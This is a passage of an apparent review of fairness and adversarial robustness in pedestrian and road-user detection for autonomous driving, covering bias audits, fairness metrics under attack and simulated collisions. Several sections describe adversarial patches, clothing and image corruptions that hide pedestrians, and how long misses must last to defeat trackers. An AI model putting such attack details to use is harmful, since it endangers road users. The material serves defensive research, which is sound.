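- **Occlusion** does not explain it. When they removed partly hidden people, the gap at an IoU of 0.75 grew slightly, to 12.5 points.
- **Darkness** doesn't seem to explain it either, since the gap was also present by day. At night, one detector scored higher for darker skin, but the night images contained only 15 people in that group.
- **Labelling** may explain part of it. BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while COCO's generally don't. When they trained one version of Faster R-CNN on BDD100K instead of COCO, the gap fell from 9.5 to 6.3 points.

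The gap could also be due to chance. The test contained 387 people with lighter skin and only 100 with darker skin, and Wilson and colleagues calculate that the score for the smaller group could be off by 17 points. They point out that the gap appeared in every model they tried, but as in Brandão's study, all the models were tested on the same people.

Li and colleagues changed their conclusion about skin tone between versions of their paper. According to Pathiraja and colleagues, the first version, *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, found that detectors miss people with darker skin more often. The later version reports average miss rates of 30.2% for lighter skin and 29.7% for darker skin and concludes that there is no large difference, although one sentence still lists skin tone among the significant biases.

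The average miss rate is nearly the same for people with lighter and darker skin, but the two types of detector differ in opposite directions. The four general detectors missed more people with lighter skin (6.2%) than with darker skin (3.6%), while the four pedestrian-only detectors missed slightly more people with darker skin (55.8%) than with lighter skin (54.1%).

The two audits conflict less than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues appear to have used Wilson and colleagues' skin-tone labels, since the counts match exactly, but for a different part of BDD100K. They also required an IoU of only 0.5, a threshold at which Wilson and colleagues had found almost no gap. Neither study shows that detectors generally miss people with darker skin more often, but Wilson and colleagues' result on box placement still points to a possible problem.

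Pathiraja and colleagues found that the difference in detection between skin tones depends on the choice of images. They ran DETR on FACET, a collection of 32,000 photographs made for fairness tests, which labels skin tone on a ten-step scale. DETR did better on lighter skin, and its recall generally remained higher there when they used 1,000 examples of each tone. But when they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. In CARLA, skin tone made little difference, though the simulated pedestrians had only their faces and hands bare, and each skin tone had just one pedestrian model.

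Class weights can't correct a gap like this, because both groups belong to the class "person". Wilson and colleagues instead used the skin-tone labels to give errors on people with darker skin three times the weight during training. At an IoU of 0.75, AP rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker skin and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter skin. Scores varied by two or three points between training runs, so part of the gain may be due to chance, but there was no sign that improving detection for one group worsened it for the other.

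### Pose and hidden legs

The largest audit, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), examined pedestrians' poses and which parts of their bodies the camera could see. It tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, so a program could work out each person's pose without anyone labelling it by hand.

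At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The table shows how much higher the miss rate was for some groups.

| Group that detectors missed more often | Compared with | Difference in miss rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and close together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | At least one elbow clearly bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
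| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |
| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden | The same point visible | 4.7 |

The lower detection rate for side views is a particular concern because people whom a driver sees from the side are usually crossing the road. People with straight, closed legs are usually standing still, perhaps waiting at a kerb. Rarity in the data can't explain the result for elbows, because people with straight elbows outnumbered the others three to one.

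The differences for hidden joints are harder to interpret. A pedestrian whose ankles are hidden behind a parked car probably has other parts of the body hidden too, so the 21-point difference does not measure the effect of hiding a single joint. It still shows how poorly detectors handle the common situation of a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars with only the upper body visible.

A pedestrian's size in the image explains very little of the effect of pose. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded pedestrians up to 110 pixels tall, every difference kept its direction, and the average differences for pose changed by less than 1.5 points. Better detectors tended to have smaller differences, whereas Li and colleagues' results show the opposite for age. Cascade R-CNN missed only 5.6% of pedestrians and had the smallest differences overall.

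### Wheelchairs and other mobility aids

Audits have covered disability far less than age or skin tone. Li and colleagues left disability out because they considered it hard to identify reliably from a vehicle's camera. The data have also been poorly suited to studying detection on roads. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), one dataset with over 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames shows only indoor settings such as hospitals. Another, which includes mobility scooters, has just 5,819 images.

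*PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal, distinguishes nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids and compares seven detectors on them. With such labels, researchers can check whether a detector finds a wheelchair user at all, which the standard nuScenes score cannot show. Beyond detection, AutoSpies' *UK Study Claims Autonomous Vehicles Consider Race, Age, Disabilities And Gender* (2026) reports a claim that these characteristics affect whether a vehicle brakes for a pedestrian.

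### What the audits suggest about attacks

If a detector is less confident about children or people seen from the side, those pedestrians have smaller detection margins and should be easier to hide. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured miss rates at several confidence thresholds, which allows a rough check of this for pose. If an attack lowered every score by 0.5 without moving any boxes, a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would miss exactly the people it would miss without an attack at a threshold of 0.75.

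Such an attack would raise the overall miss rate of F2DNet, a pedestrian-only detector, from 11.4% to 39.5%. The disadvantage for people with straight, closed legs would grow from 2.9 to 10.8 points, and the disadvantage of a side view compared with a rear view would grow from 4.8 to 7.7 points. For ALFNet, the miss rate would rise from 34.1% to 60.6%, but the disadvantage of a side view would fall slightly, from 9.8 to 9.2 points. An attack that affected everyone equally could therefore widen an existing gap on one detector and leave it almost unchanged on another.

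Real attacks don't lower every score by the same amount, so the only way to learn how they affect different groups is to attack a pedestrian detector and report the results by age, skin tone or disability. No study seems to have done this, and the closest ones are about faces.

*Two-Face* (2021) tested commercial face-analysis systems on photographs of Black and white men and women, with and without what it calls adversarial filters. Without a filter, gender-prediction accuracy differed by at most 3 points between the four groups. With a filter that adds colour noise, the difference reached 36 points for Microsoft's system. Age-prediction accuracy already differed by at least 10 points without a filter, and the same colour-noise filter reduced the difference on every system. This suggests an attack can widen or narrow a gap depending on the task. However, these systems label a face, whereas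 a pedestrian detector first has to find the person.

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) studied whether software finds people in corrupted images when there is no attacker. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and random noise, to 66,662 photographs at five strengths each. They then ran the more than five million resulting images through three commercial and three academic face detectors. They compared each detector's output with its own output on the clean photograph, which separates the effect of the corruption from faces the detector had already missed.

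The corruptions changed the results more for older people than for middle-aged people, and usually more for people who looked masculine than for those who looked feminine. All six detectors were less robust for people with darker skin, but this difference disappeared in dim light. An earlier version, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), estimated that the risk of an error was about 25% higher for people with darker skin.

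These results may not carry over to attacks on pedestrian detectors, because Dooley and colleagues excluded adversarial noise. Clothing also covers most of a pedestrian, leaving a smaller share of skin visible than on a face. This difference may explain why the earlier face-detection studies reviewed in *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) consistently found a disadvantage for darker skin, while the pedestrian audits have conflicting results.

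Children are the most urgent group to test, because detectors already perform much worse on children than on adults even without an attack, and the test of defences against adversarial clothing included only two tall adults.

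## How to measure whether protection is evenly shared

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cars and 1,000 cyclists. Without an attack, the detector finds 900 of the cars and 600 of the cyclists. Under attack, it finds 720 of the cars and 450 of the cyclists, all of which it had found without the attack. Which group the attack hit harder depends on how the loss is measured. The detection rate fell by 18 percentage points for cars and 15 for cyclists, but the detector lost 20% of its car detections and 25% of its cyclist detections.

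### Comparing detection rates

A group's detection rate is 1 minus its miss rate. If group g has n members and the detector finds a of them, the rate is r_g = a/n. Most fairness measures compare these rates:

| Measure | Formula | Before attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group detection | min r_g | 60% | 45% |
| Gap between groups | max r_g − min r_g | 30 points | 27 points |
| Ratio of detection rates | min r_g / max r_g | 0.67 | 0.63 |
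| Ratio of miss rates | (1 − min r_g) / (1 − max r_g) | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The attack made protection less even by the ratio of detection rates, but more even by the gap and by the ratio of miss rates. The ratio of miss rates halved because the detector now misses almost three times as many cars as before, which doesn't help cyclists. The detector still misses cyclists about twice as often as cars.

With two groups, the gap has the same size as the equal opportunity difference, a common measure in research on fair algorithms. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equal opportunity as equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan whichever group they belong to, and in detection it means that road users who are present are equally likely to be found. The difference is therefore one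 group's miss rate minus the other's. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found such a difference between children and adults, with detectors missing children more often.

Making one measure more equal can make another less equal. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. After adversarial training, their small neural network recognised high-earning men 9.9 percentage points more often than high-earning women under attack. They then trained it to predict high incomes at more similar rates for men and women. The gap between those rates halved, from 18.9 to 9.6 points, but the network now recognised high-earning women 9.8 points more often than high-earning men. Each group's detection rate would reveal such a reversal, which a study that reports only one fairness measure could miss.

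### Distance from the decision boundary

Two groups can have the same detection rate and still differ in how easily an attacker could hide them. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this difference robustness bias. They compare how far each group's images are from the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes. In their illustration, two classifiers label every example correctly. An attacker who can alter each example only by a fixed amount could change the first classifier's answer for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other. For the second classifier, the figure is 30% for both subgroups.

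If d is an image's distance from the boundary and ε is the attacker's budget, the share of group P that is safe is

I_P(ε) = (members of P that are correctly classified and have d > ε) / (all members of P)

Robustness bias is the difference between P and everyone else, this time among correctly classified images only:

RB(P, ε) = | Pr(d > ε, in P) − Pr(d > ε, not in P) |

The choice of denominator changes the measured gap. Suppose the attack in the example is the best possible one within its budget, so the objects it fails to hide are the safe ones. The first formula then gives 72% for cars and 45% for cyclists, a gap of 27 points. The second formula leaves out objects that the detector missed even without the attack. It gives 80% for cars and 75% for cyclists, a robustness bias of only 5 points.

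Nanda and colleagues also combine all budgets into one number by measuring the area A under the curve of I_P as ε grows:

σ(P) = (A_P − A_rest) / A_rest

The area equals the group's average distance from the boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero. A σ of −0.2 means this average is 20% shorter for P than for everyone else. The average can hide a few members who are very close to the boundary.

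The exact distance from an image to the decision boundary is impractical to compute for deep networks. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the boundary can't be further away than the change that crossed it. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image, gives a lower limit, but for the smoothed classifier rather than the original. Nanda and colleagues checked both approaches on a simple model whose exact distances they could calculate. Across 151 groups from five datasets, each of two attacks correctly showed whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, and smoothing did so in 101. A bias that appears with only one method is therefore weak evidence that protection is uneven.

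For detectors, the closest equivalent to a classifier's boundary distance is Xu and colleagues' estimate of how much an image must change before a person's score falls to the detection threshold. They don't present it as a guaranteed distance, and they calculate it only for people the detector has found. A comparison of cars and cyclists would have to assign missed objects a distance of zero. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, used boundary distances for classifiers but compared error rates for face detectors.

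### GF-Score

*GF-Score*, a method from April 2026, summarises differences between classes without running an attack. It builds on *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which rates classifiers on images from a generative model. Each image gets the score

g = √(π/2) × max(p_true − p_wrong, 0)

where p_true is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class and p_wrong is the probability of the most likely wrong one. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, the score is 0.81. GREAT Score averages g over all images, while GF-Score averages it within each class k, which gives Ω_k, and then compares the K classes. The last column of the table assumes that cars average 0.5 and cyclists 0.3.

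| GF-Score measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness disparity index (RDI) | max Ω_k − min Ω_k | 0.2 |
| Gini coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ \|Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ\| / (2K² × mean Ω) | 0.125 |
| Worst-class robustness | min Ω_k | 0.3 |
| Penalised score | mean Ω − 0.5 × RDI | 0.3 |

Both papers describe the score as certified, meaning that an attacker would have to change an image by at least this much, on average, to change its label. They measure the change by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. This claim doesn't hold in general. GF-Score first adjusts the classifier's probabilities with a setting called the temperature, which affects neither the predicted label nor how much an image must change to alter it. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised one classifier's score from 0.55 to 0.80. At a temperature close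 to zero, every correctly classified ImageNet image would score about 1.25, even if a tiny change could alter its label. The proof in *GREAT Score* also has a gap, because it derives a limit for changes to the generative model's random input and then applies it to changes in the image.

The score is better understood as an average confidence margin, but it can still be useful. GF-Score's ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers had a correlation of 0.87 with a ranking based on strong attacks. Li, Chen and Ho also tested a face-analysis service that predicts gender. Its GF-Score was 0.98 on old faces and 0.77 on young ones, and under a real black-box attack it predicted gender correctly for 84% of the old faces and 73% of the young ones.

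GF-Score would need several changes to work for detectors. Because a detector can miss a cyclist, the margin would have to measure how far a well-placed box's score is above the detection threshold. It would also have to account for cases where a second box still detects the cyclist after the first disappears. The generative model would have to produce street scenes with accurate boxes and realistic cyclists, or developers could use real labelled scenes instead.

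A guarantee would also require a limit on how much an attack can change the detector's output. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on defending aerial detection of cars, cites two methods that offer such guarantees. Median smoothing (2020) takes the median of a detector's results over many noisy copies of an image, and ObjectSeeker (2023) hides parts of the image to counter patches. *ARMOR* uses a simpler measure, the detector's average confidence over all real objects. Comparing that average between cars and cyclists would show much of what GF-Score shows for classifiers.

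### The choice of attack and budget

A different attack can reverse the result. Suppose a second attack leaves 630 cars and 480 cyclists detected. Cars have lost 30% of their detections and cyclists 20%, so cars look more vulnerable by the relative measure too. Real detectors show similar reversals. In LiDAR tests by Chandorkar and colleagues, PointPillars lost more AP on cars when the attack added points, but more on vulnerable road users when it moved existing points.

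An attacker who can use either method will choose whichever works on the target, so the fairest test counts an object as protected only if the detector finds it under both. The number of objects that pass this test can't be calculated from the totals for each attack. For cyclists, it could be anywhere from 330, if the attacks hide entirely different cyclists, to 450, if they overlap as much as possible. A study therefore has to record the result for each object under each attack.

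Whether an attack budget is equal for objects of different sizes also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a car's box is 200 by 100 pixels and a cyclist's is 40 by 80. If an attack can change every colour value in the box by up to 8 levels, the largest possible L2 distance is 2.5 times as great for the car. If the attack instead has the same L2 budget for both, spread evenly over each box, it can change each of the cyclist's pixels 2.5 times as much.

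Patches raise the same problem. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 8% of the car's box and 50% of the cyclist's. Liang and colleagues instead make the patch half as wide as the box's shorter side, which would cover 12.5% of both boxes. A fixed size measures how one particular patch affects the detection of each road user, while a scaled size measures how well the detector works when the same share of each object is covered. Both are reasonable measurements, so researchers should state which one they use.

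### Who counts in the success rate

The same 180 hidden cars and 150 hidden cyclists can produce very different attack success rates, depending on the denominator and on whether objects the detector missed before the attack count as successes.

| What counts as a success | Divided by | Cars | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects hidden by the attack | Objects detected before | 20% | 25% |
| Objects hidden by the attack | All objects | 18% | 15% |
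| All objects missed under attack | All objects | 28% | 55% |

Chandorkar and colleagues use the first denominator, a choice that changed the ASR on Waymo by at most 2 percentage points at their usual threshold. But they report that comparison by detector, not by class, and the difference should be larger for classes that the detector often misses even without an attack.

Leaving out people the model misses even without an attack can also make a poor model look robust. Liang and colleagues tested their patch against MiniCPM-V 4.6, a compact vision-language model, and counted only the 366 of 999 Waymo images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. The patch succeeded on only 9.6% of those 366 images. Without any patch, the model found the person in just 51% of the 999 images.

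Counting images instead of people causes another distortion. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of hiding each of three pedestrians in an image, independently of the others. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it hid at least one person, which would happen in 66% of such images. Teli and Oh counted an image as resistant if the detector still found at least one object of the class, which would happen in 97%. People who walk in groups can therefore look very vulnerable or very safe, depending on the method.

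### The confidence threshold

The figures for the 1,000 cars and 1,000 cyclists also depend on the detector's threshold. In tests by Chandorkar and colleagues, lower thresholds made attacks look less successful. Suppose the figures above apply at a threshold of 0.5, and many of the missed cyclists have scores between 0.15 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0.15, the detector might find 960 cars and 800 cyclists before the attack, and 816 cars and 720 cyclists under attack. Cars would then lose 15% of their detections and cyclists only 10%. Reporting results at several thresholds would reveal such a reversal, but studies should report false boxes too.

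Developers could also use a lower threshold for cyclists than for cars. Hardt and colleagues propose a similar method for other decisions, setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates. This is possible for cyclists because the detector outputs their class, but not for children if the only class is "pedestrian". It may also fail when conditions change, as they do under attack. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that two existing methods choose a threshold for each class on data similar to the training data, so they can't guarantee a miss rate in other conditions.

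### Small samples

Even with 1,000 cars and 1,000 cyclists, some of the differences could be due to chance. The standard 95% confidence interval for a difference between two detection rates is

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

For detection under attack, this gives a gap of 27 ± 4.2 points, so the detector clearly finds cars more often. The same formula, applied to the shares of objects that the attack hid, gives a difference in relative loss of 5 ± 4.3 points, which barely excludes zero. The difference in absolute loss is 3 ± 3.3 points, so it could be zero. This is also the amount by which the gap narrowed under attack, from 30 to 27 points, so the narrowing may be due to chance.

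If the test included 100 cyclists instead of 1,000 and the percentages stayed the same, the difference in relative loss would be 5 ± 11 points, so the test could no longer show which group lost more.

These intervals are calculated as if every object were a different road user. If the 1,000 cyclists were 50 people filmed in 20 frames each, and the detector either found a person in all 20 frames or missed them in all 20, the effective sample size would be 50. The margin of error for the cyclists' detection rate would then grow from about 3 to 14 percentage points.

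When a test compares many groups, chance alone can produce large gaps. If a detector finds 60% of each of ten groups in the long run, and a test includes 100 members of each, the best and worst groups will typically differ by about 15 percentage points. GF-Score's RDI has the same weakness because it compares only the highest and lowest class. The paper's margin of error for the RDI is 0.14 with 1,000 images per class, which is larger than the lowest RDI it reports for CIFAR-10 (0.11).

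### What counts as fair

Even with perfect measurements, developers still have to decide what to aim for. Suppose they can replace the original detector with one of three others, A, B and C. The table shows how many of the 1,000 cars and 1,000 cyclists each detector finds under attack. In the last column, a missed car counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cyclist as 5, because cyclists have less protection in a crash.

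| Detector | Cars found | Cyclists found | Gap | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 720 | 450 | 27 points | 3,030 |
| A | 450 | 450 | 0 points | 3,300 |
| B | 600 | 520 | 8 points | 2,800 |
| C | 850 | 500 | 35 points | 2,650 |

Someone who wants equal robustness would choose A. One reason to want it, given by Nanda and colleagues, is that an attacker should have no incentive to target one group rather than another. Another is that cyclists didn't choose to be harder to detect than cars.

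Someone who wants the best protection for the worst-off group would choose detector B. *GF-Score* bases its worst-class measure on this principle, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls. The principle prevents a large group's gains from outweighing a small group's losses, and it suits cases where the attacker can pick the weakest target. But a small gain for the worst-off group can come with a much larger loss for another group. Detector B finds 20 more cyclists than C but 250 fewer cars.

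C causes the least expected injury. The case for minimizing expected injury is that it counts an injury the same whoever suffers it. But the choice depends on estimates that people may dispute. B would be better than C if missing a cyclist were more than 12.5 times as harmful as missing a car, and that threshold would be higher on roads with more cars than cyclists.

The main problem with equality as a goal is that a measure of it can improve because one group becomes worse off, even though nobody benefits. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Detector A is an example, because it finds 270 fewer cars than the original detector and no additional cyclists. Hardt and colleagues point out that a system that gives everyone the same answer satisfies their fairness criteria, so a detector that finds nobody would count as perfectly equal.

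Levelling down can also mislead people who compare real models. *GF-Score* calls Wu2020 the fairest of its 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers because its RDI is 0.11, compared with 0.32 for Augustin_WRN_ext. But Wu2020's strongest class scores 0.16 and Augustin_WRN_ext's weakest scores 0.34, so every class scores higher with Augustin_WRN_ext. The Gini coefficient, which takes the average into account, reverses the order, at 0.19 for Wu2020 and 0.11 for Augustin_WRN_ext. Rivas and Frank also found some levelling down in their income classifiers.

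A gap is a useful warning that one group may need more protection, but shrinking the gap is a poor goal. Defenders of equality can reply that developers could look for a smaller gap only among detectors that make no group worse off. In the example, that rule excludes A and B and leaves only C, whose gap is wider than the original detector's.

A better rule is to set a minimum detection rate under attack for every group, then choose the detector with the least expected harm among those that meet it. With a minimum of 50%, B and C would qualify, and the choice would be C. Setting the minimum still takes judgement, but the rule protects small groups without rewarding developers for making car detection worse.

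### What a study should report

*MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of vulnerable road users and the small vehicles they ride, is a good example of how to report results, although its benchmark doesn't include attacks. It breaks down detection results by class and by object size (small, medium and large). RF-DETR had the best overall mAP, 72.6 compared with 68.7 for YOLO11, but YOLO11 was better at detecting small pedestrians and cyclists.

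Researchers testing robustness could fill in the table below for each attack, adding columns for pedestrians, motorcyclists and any other groups they can identify. The figures come from the example, and a dash marks any value missing from the example.

| Item | Cars | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Objects tested / different road users | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Typical box size in pixels (or number of LiDAR points) | 200 × 100 | 40 × 80 |
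| Attacker's access and budget | – | – |
| Confidence threshold / required IoU | 0.5 / – | 0.5 / – |
| Detected before attack | 900 | 600 |
| Detected under attack | 720 | 450 |
| Miss rate before / under attack | 10% / 28% | 40% / 55% |
| 95% interval for miss rate under attack | 25–31% | 52–58% |
| Hidden by the attack, as a share of those detected before | 20% | 25% |
| Detected under every attack tested | – | – |
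| False boxes per frame before / under attack | – | – |

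## From missed detections to collisions, and what approval rules require

A car that misses a cyclist in one camera frame has often detected them in earlier frames and may detect them again in time to brake. Whether the miss leads to a collision depends on the tracking software, the other sensors, and the car's speed and distance.

### How long an attack has to last

Tracking software links detections from frame to frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule in which the tracker starts following an object after it has been detected in H consecutive frames, and drops it only after R consecutive frames without a detection. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research tracker uses R = 40. At 20 frames per second, an attack would have to hide a tracked person for 0.3 seconds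 to make Apollo drop them, and for 2 seconds with the research tracker.

Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in 70% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that the detector misses the pedestrian in all of the next six frames is 12%, and the chance that it misses them in all of the next forty is less than one in a million. If the attack hides the pedestrian in 98% of frames, these chances rise to 89% and 45%. Real misses tend to cluster because consecutive frames look alike, so long runs of misses are probably more common than this calculation suggests.

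To cause a collision, the misses also have to continue until the car is too close to stop. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop. With hard braking (6 m/s²), that is 10 metres at 40 km/h and 16 metres at 50 km/h. If the car detects a pedestrian at a shorter distance, braking can reduce the speed of the impact but can't prevent the collision.

Wang and colleagues tested three existing attacks on stop signs in a driving simulator. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71% of frames, but the car never ran a stop sign. The attacks worked best from far away, and the detector found the sign again before the car had to brake. They then designed a new attack, SysAdv, to work at the distances that matter for braking. It raised the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign by about 70 percentage points. *AdROD* later used SysAdv's patches to test its defence.

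They also tested an existing adversarial T-shirt and a SysAdv version of it. They added the pattern digitally to real videos and measured how often three detectors missed the wearer at each distance. They then made the simulated car miss detections at the same rates. The table shows how often the car hit the pedestrian, with ten runs per figure.

| Speed | YOLOv2, existing / SysAdv | YOLOv3, existing / SysAdv | YOLOv5, existing / SysAdv |
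|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 48 km/h | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 56 km/h | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

On average, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the existing shirt and 82% with the SysAdv version. The results depended heavily on speed. The existing shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in only 4% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, but in 76% at 20 to 25 metres. At 40 km/h the car could still brake in time once the shirt stopped hiding the pedestrian, but at 56 km/h it needed about 20 metres to stop.

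The collision rates may overstate the effect of the shirts, because Wang and colleagues report no rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. YOLOv2 is a weak detector at long range. Wang and colleagues left it out of the stop-sign results at the two higher speeds, where they kept only cases in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. Some of the collisions with pedestrians under YOLOv2 might therefore have happened without an attack. The simulated car also had no second sensor to fall back on.

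*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test with a printed patch. A pedestrian stood still with a patterned sheet of A4 paper on their chest while a car with a phone camera approached at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector, missed the person for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the car reached them. With a blank sheet, the detector's confidence was above 0.9.

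At 7 km/h, a car can stop within half a metre, so a detector that misses someone over the last 4 metres wastes nearly all of the available time. The paper argues that attacks from further away are unlikely to be a serious risk, but this doesn't hold at normal city speeds, because at 50 km/h a car can no longer avoid hitting a pedestrian 4 metres away.

### A pedestrian, a car and a cyclist

Tracking does little to protect a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because the car has no earlier detections to rely on. Suppose the pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs 16 metres to stop, which leaves 4 metres, or about five frames, to detect the pedestrian. Apollo's rule requires four detections in a row, so the car can just stop in time. If the detector misses the pedestrian in only the third frame, the count starts again and the tracker needs seven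 frames. The car then hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h, even if its brakes respond instantly.

A car ahead has usually been in view for a long time, and the gap closes more slowly because both vehicles are moving in the same direction. Radar can also help, since metal reflects it strongly. If a car at 80 km/h follows another at 48 km/h, the gap shrinks by 22 metres in 2.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a human driver. In the same time, the faster car would travel 56 metres towards a person standing in the road.

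A cyclist riding alongside a car is in danger when the car turns or changes lane. Emergency braking for obstacles ahead may not react to a cyclist beside the car. If the cyclist is 1.5 metres away and the car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the car reaches the cyclist in 1.5 seconds. A tracker that keeps a lost object for 0.3 seconds would have dropped the cyclist long before then, but one that keeps it for 2 seconds would not. None of the driving tests described here examined this situation.

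### Attacks on the car ahead

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that people can install in more than 300 car models. It steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. In a simulator, OpenPilot followed or approached other vehicles in six situations, such as a car ahead braking suddenly. The researchers changed its estimate of the distance to the car ahead by amounts that earlier patch attacks had caused, rather than showing it actual patches.

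OpenPilot often failed to detect the car ahead at close range, and it sometimes braked dangerously late even without an attack. Chen, Xiao and colleagues conclude that emergency braking should have its own sensors, because one attack can disable both emergency braking and cruise control if they use the same camera output. Ordinary safety mechanisms and an attentive driver could prevent more accidents than some defences that use machine learning.

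Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenPilot's model on recorded videos in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. For cars within 20 metres, the strongest attack changed the estimated distance by 34 metres on average, so a car 15 metres ahead could appear almost 50 metres away. Training on a mixture of attacks reduced the error to 6 metres. These figures are errors in estimated distance, not collisions.

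Attackers can also exploit the sensor data that cars share with each other. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack in which false data made a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane appear to be outside it. In 4 of 10 simulated cases, the approaching car braked late. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The paper's own defence detected the attack in all 22 runs, including those where the attack failed.

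In all of these tests, the people at risk were in cars. Neither OpenPilot study tested pedestrians or cyclists.

### Pedestrians who make a car stop

An attack can also make a car stop when it shouldn't. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in shirts with a red camellia that concealed an adversarial stop-sign pattern. The pedestrians were on the pavement at a junction in CARLA, and the car ran SimLingo, a driving model that uses a language model to interpret camera images. An attack counted as successful only if the car came to a complete stop because SimLingo reported a stop sign.

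A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern stopped it in 5 of 10 runs when they walked along at the car's speed, but not when they stood still. The researchers think the walking pair succeeded because the pattern stayed in view for longer.

It is less clear whether the adversarial pattern mattered. Two walking pedestrians with an ordinary picture of the flower stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and two in plain clothes stopped it once. The difference between five stops with the adversarial pattern and three with the ordinary picture could easily be due to chance. The ordinary picture also produced slightly more stop-sign reports per run than the adversarial one (23.0 compared with 22.3).

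The main risk in this test was to the car's passengers and anyone close behind. But SimLingo also reported the walking pedestrians less often with the adversarial shirts (1.6 times per run) than with plain ones (4.6 times). This could endanger them if they stepped into the road, but the study did not test that.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also describe an earlier attack in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes made a simulated car accelerate until it hit the pedestrian. They consider the attack unrealistic because the pedestrian stood motionless in the middle of the road, facing the car.

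### Which road users the attacked cars hit

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA. Both models go from sensor data to driving decisions without a separate object detector. The three attacks altered only the camera images. One blurred them, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference. The third added faint noise designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there.

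The researchers measured a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 when they blurred every camera frame, even though its LiDAR still worked normally. Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route.

Sahu and colleagues report only the total number of collisions, but the penalties make it possible to work out what the cars hit. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, a vehicle by 0.6 and a fixed object by 0.65. A run with three collisions, no other violations and a total penalty of 0.18 must therefore have involved one pedestrian and two vehicles, because 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. The same calculation for all 36 attacked runs gives these totals:

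| Driving model | Vehicles hit | Fixed objects hit | Pedestrians hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| Interfuser | 7 | 2 | 4 |

Neither model hit anything without an attack. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's better results under attack to its safety controller, which limits what the car can do. Interfuser had far fewer collisions overall than Transfuser but hit more pedestrians. Five pedestrians are too few to show that Interfuser is worse at avoiding them, especially as each model seems to have driven only once under each form of attack. Still, the total number of collisions would have hidden this difference. The total also hides any collisions with cyclists, because CARLA classes bicycles and motorcycles as vehicles.

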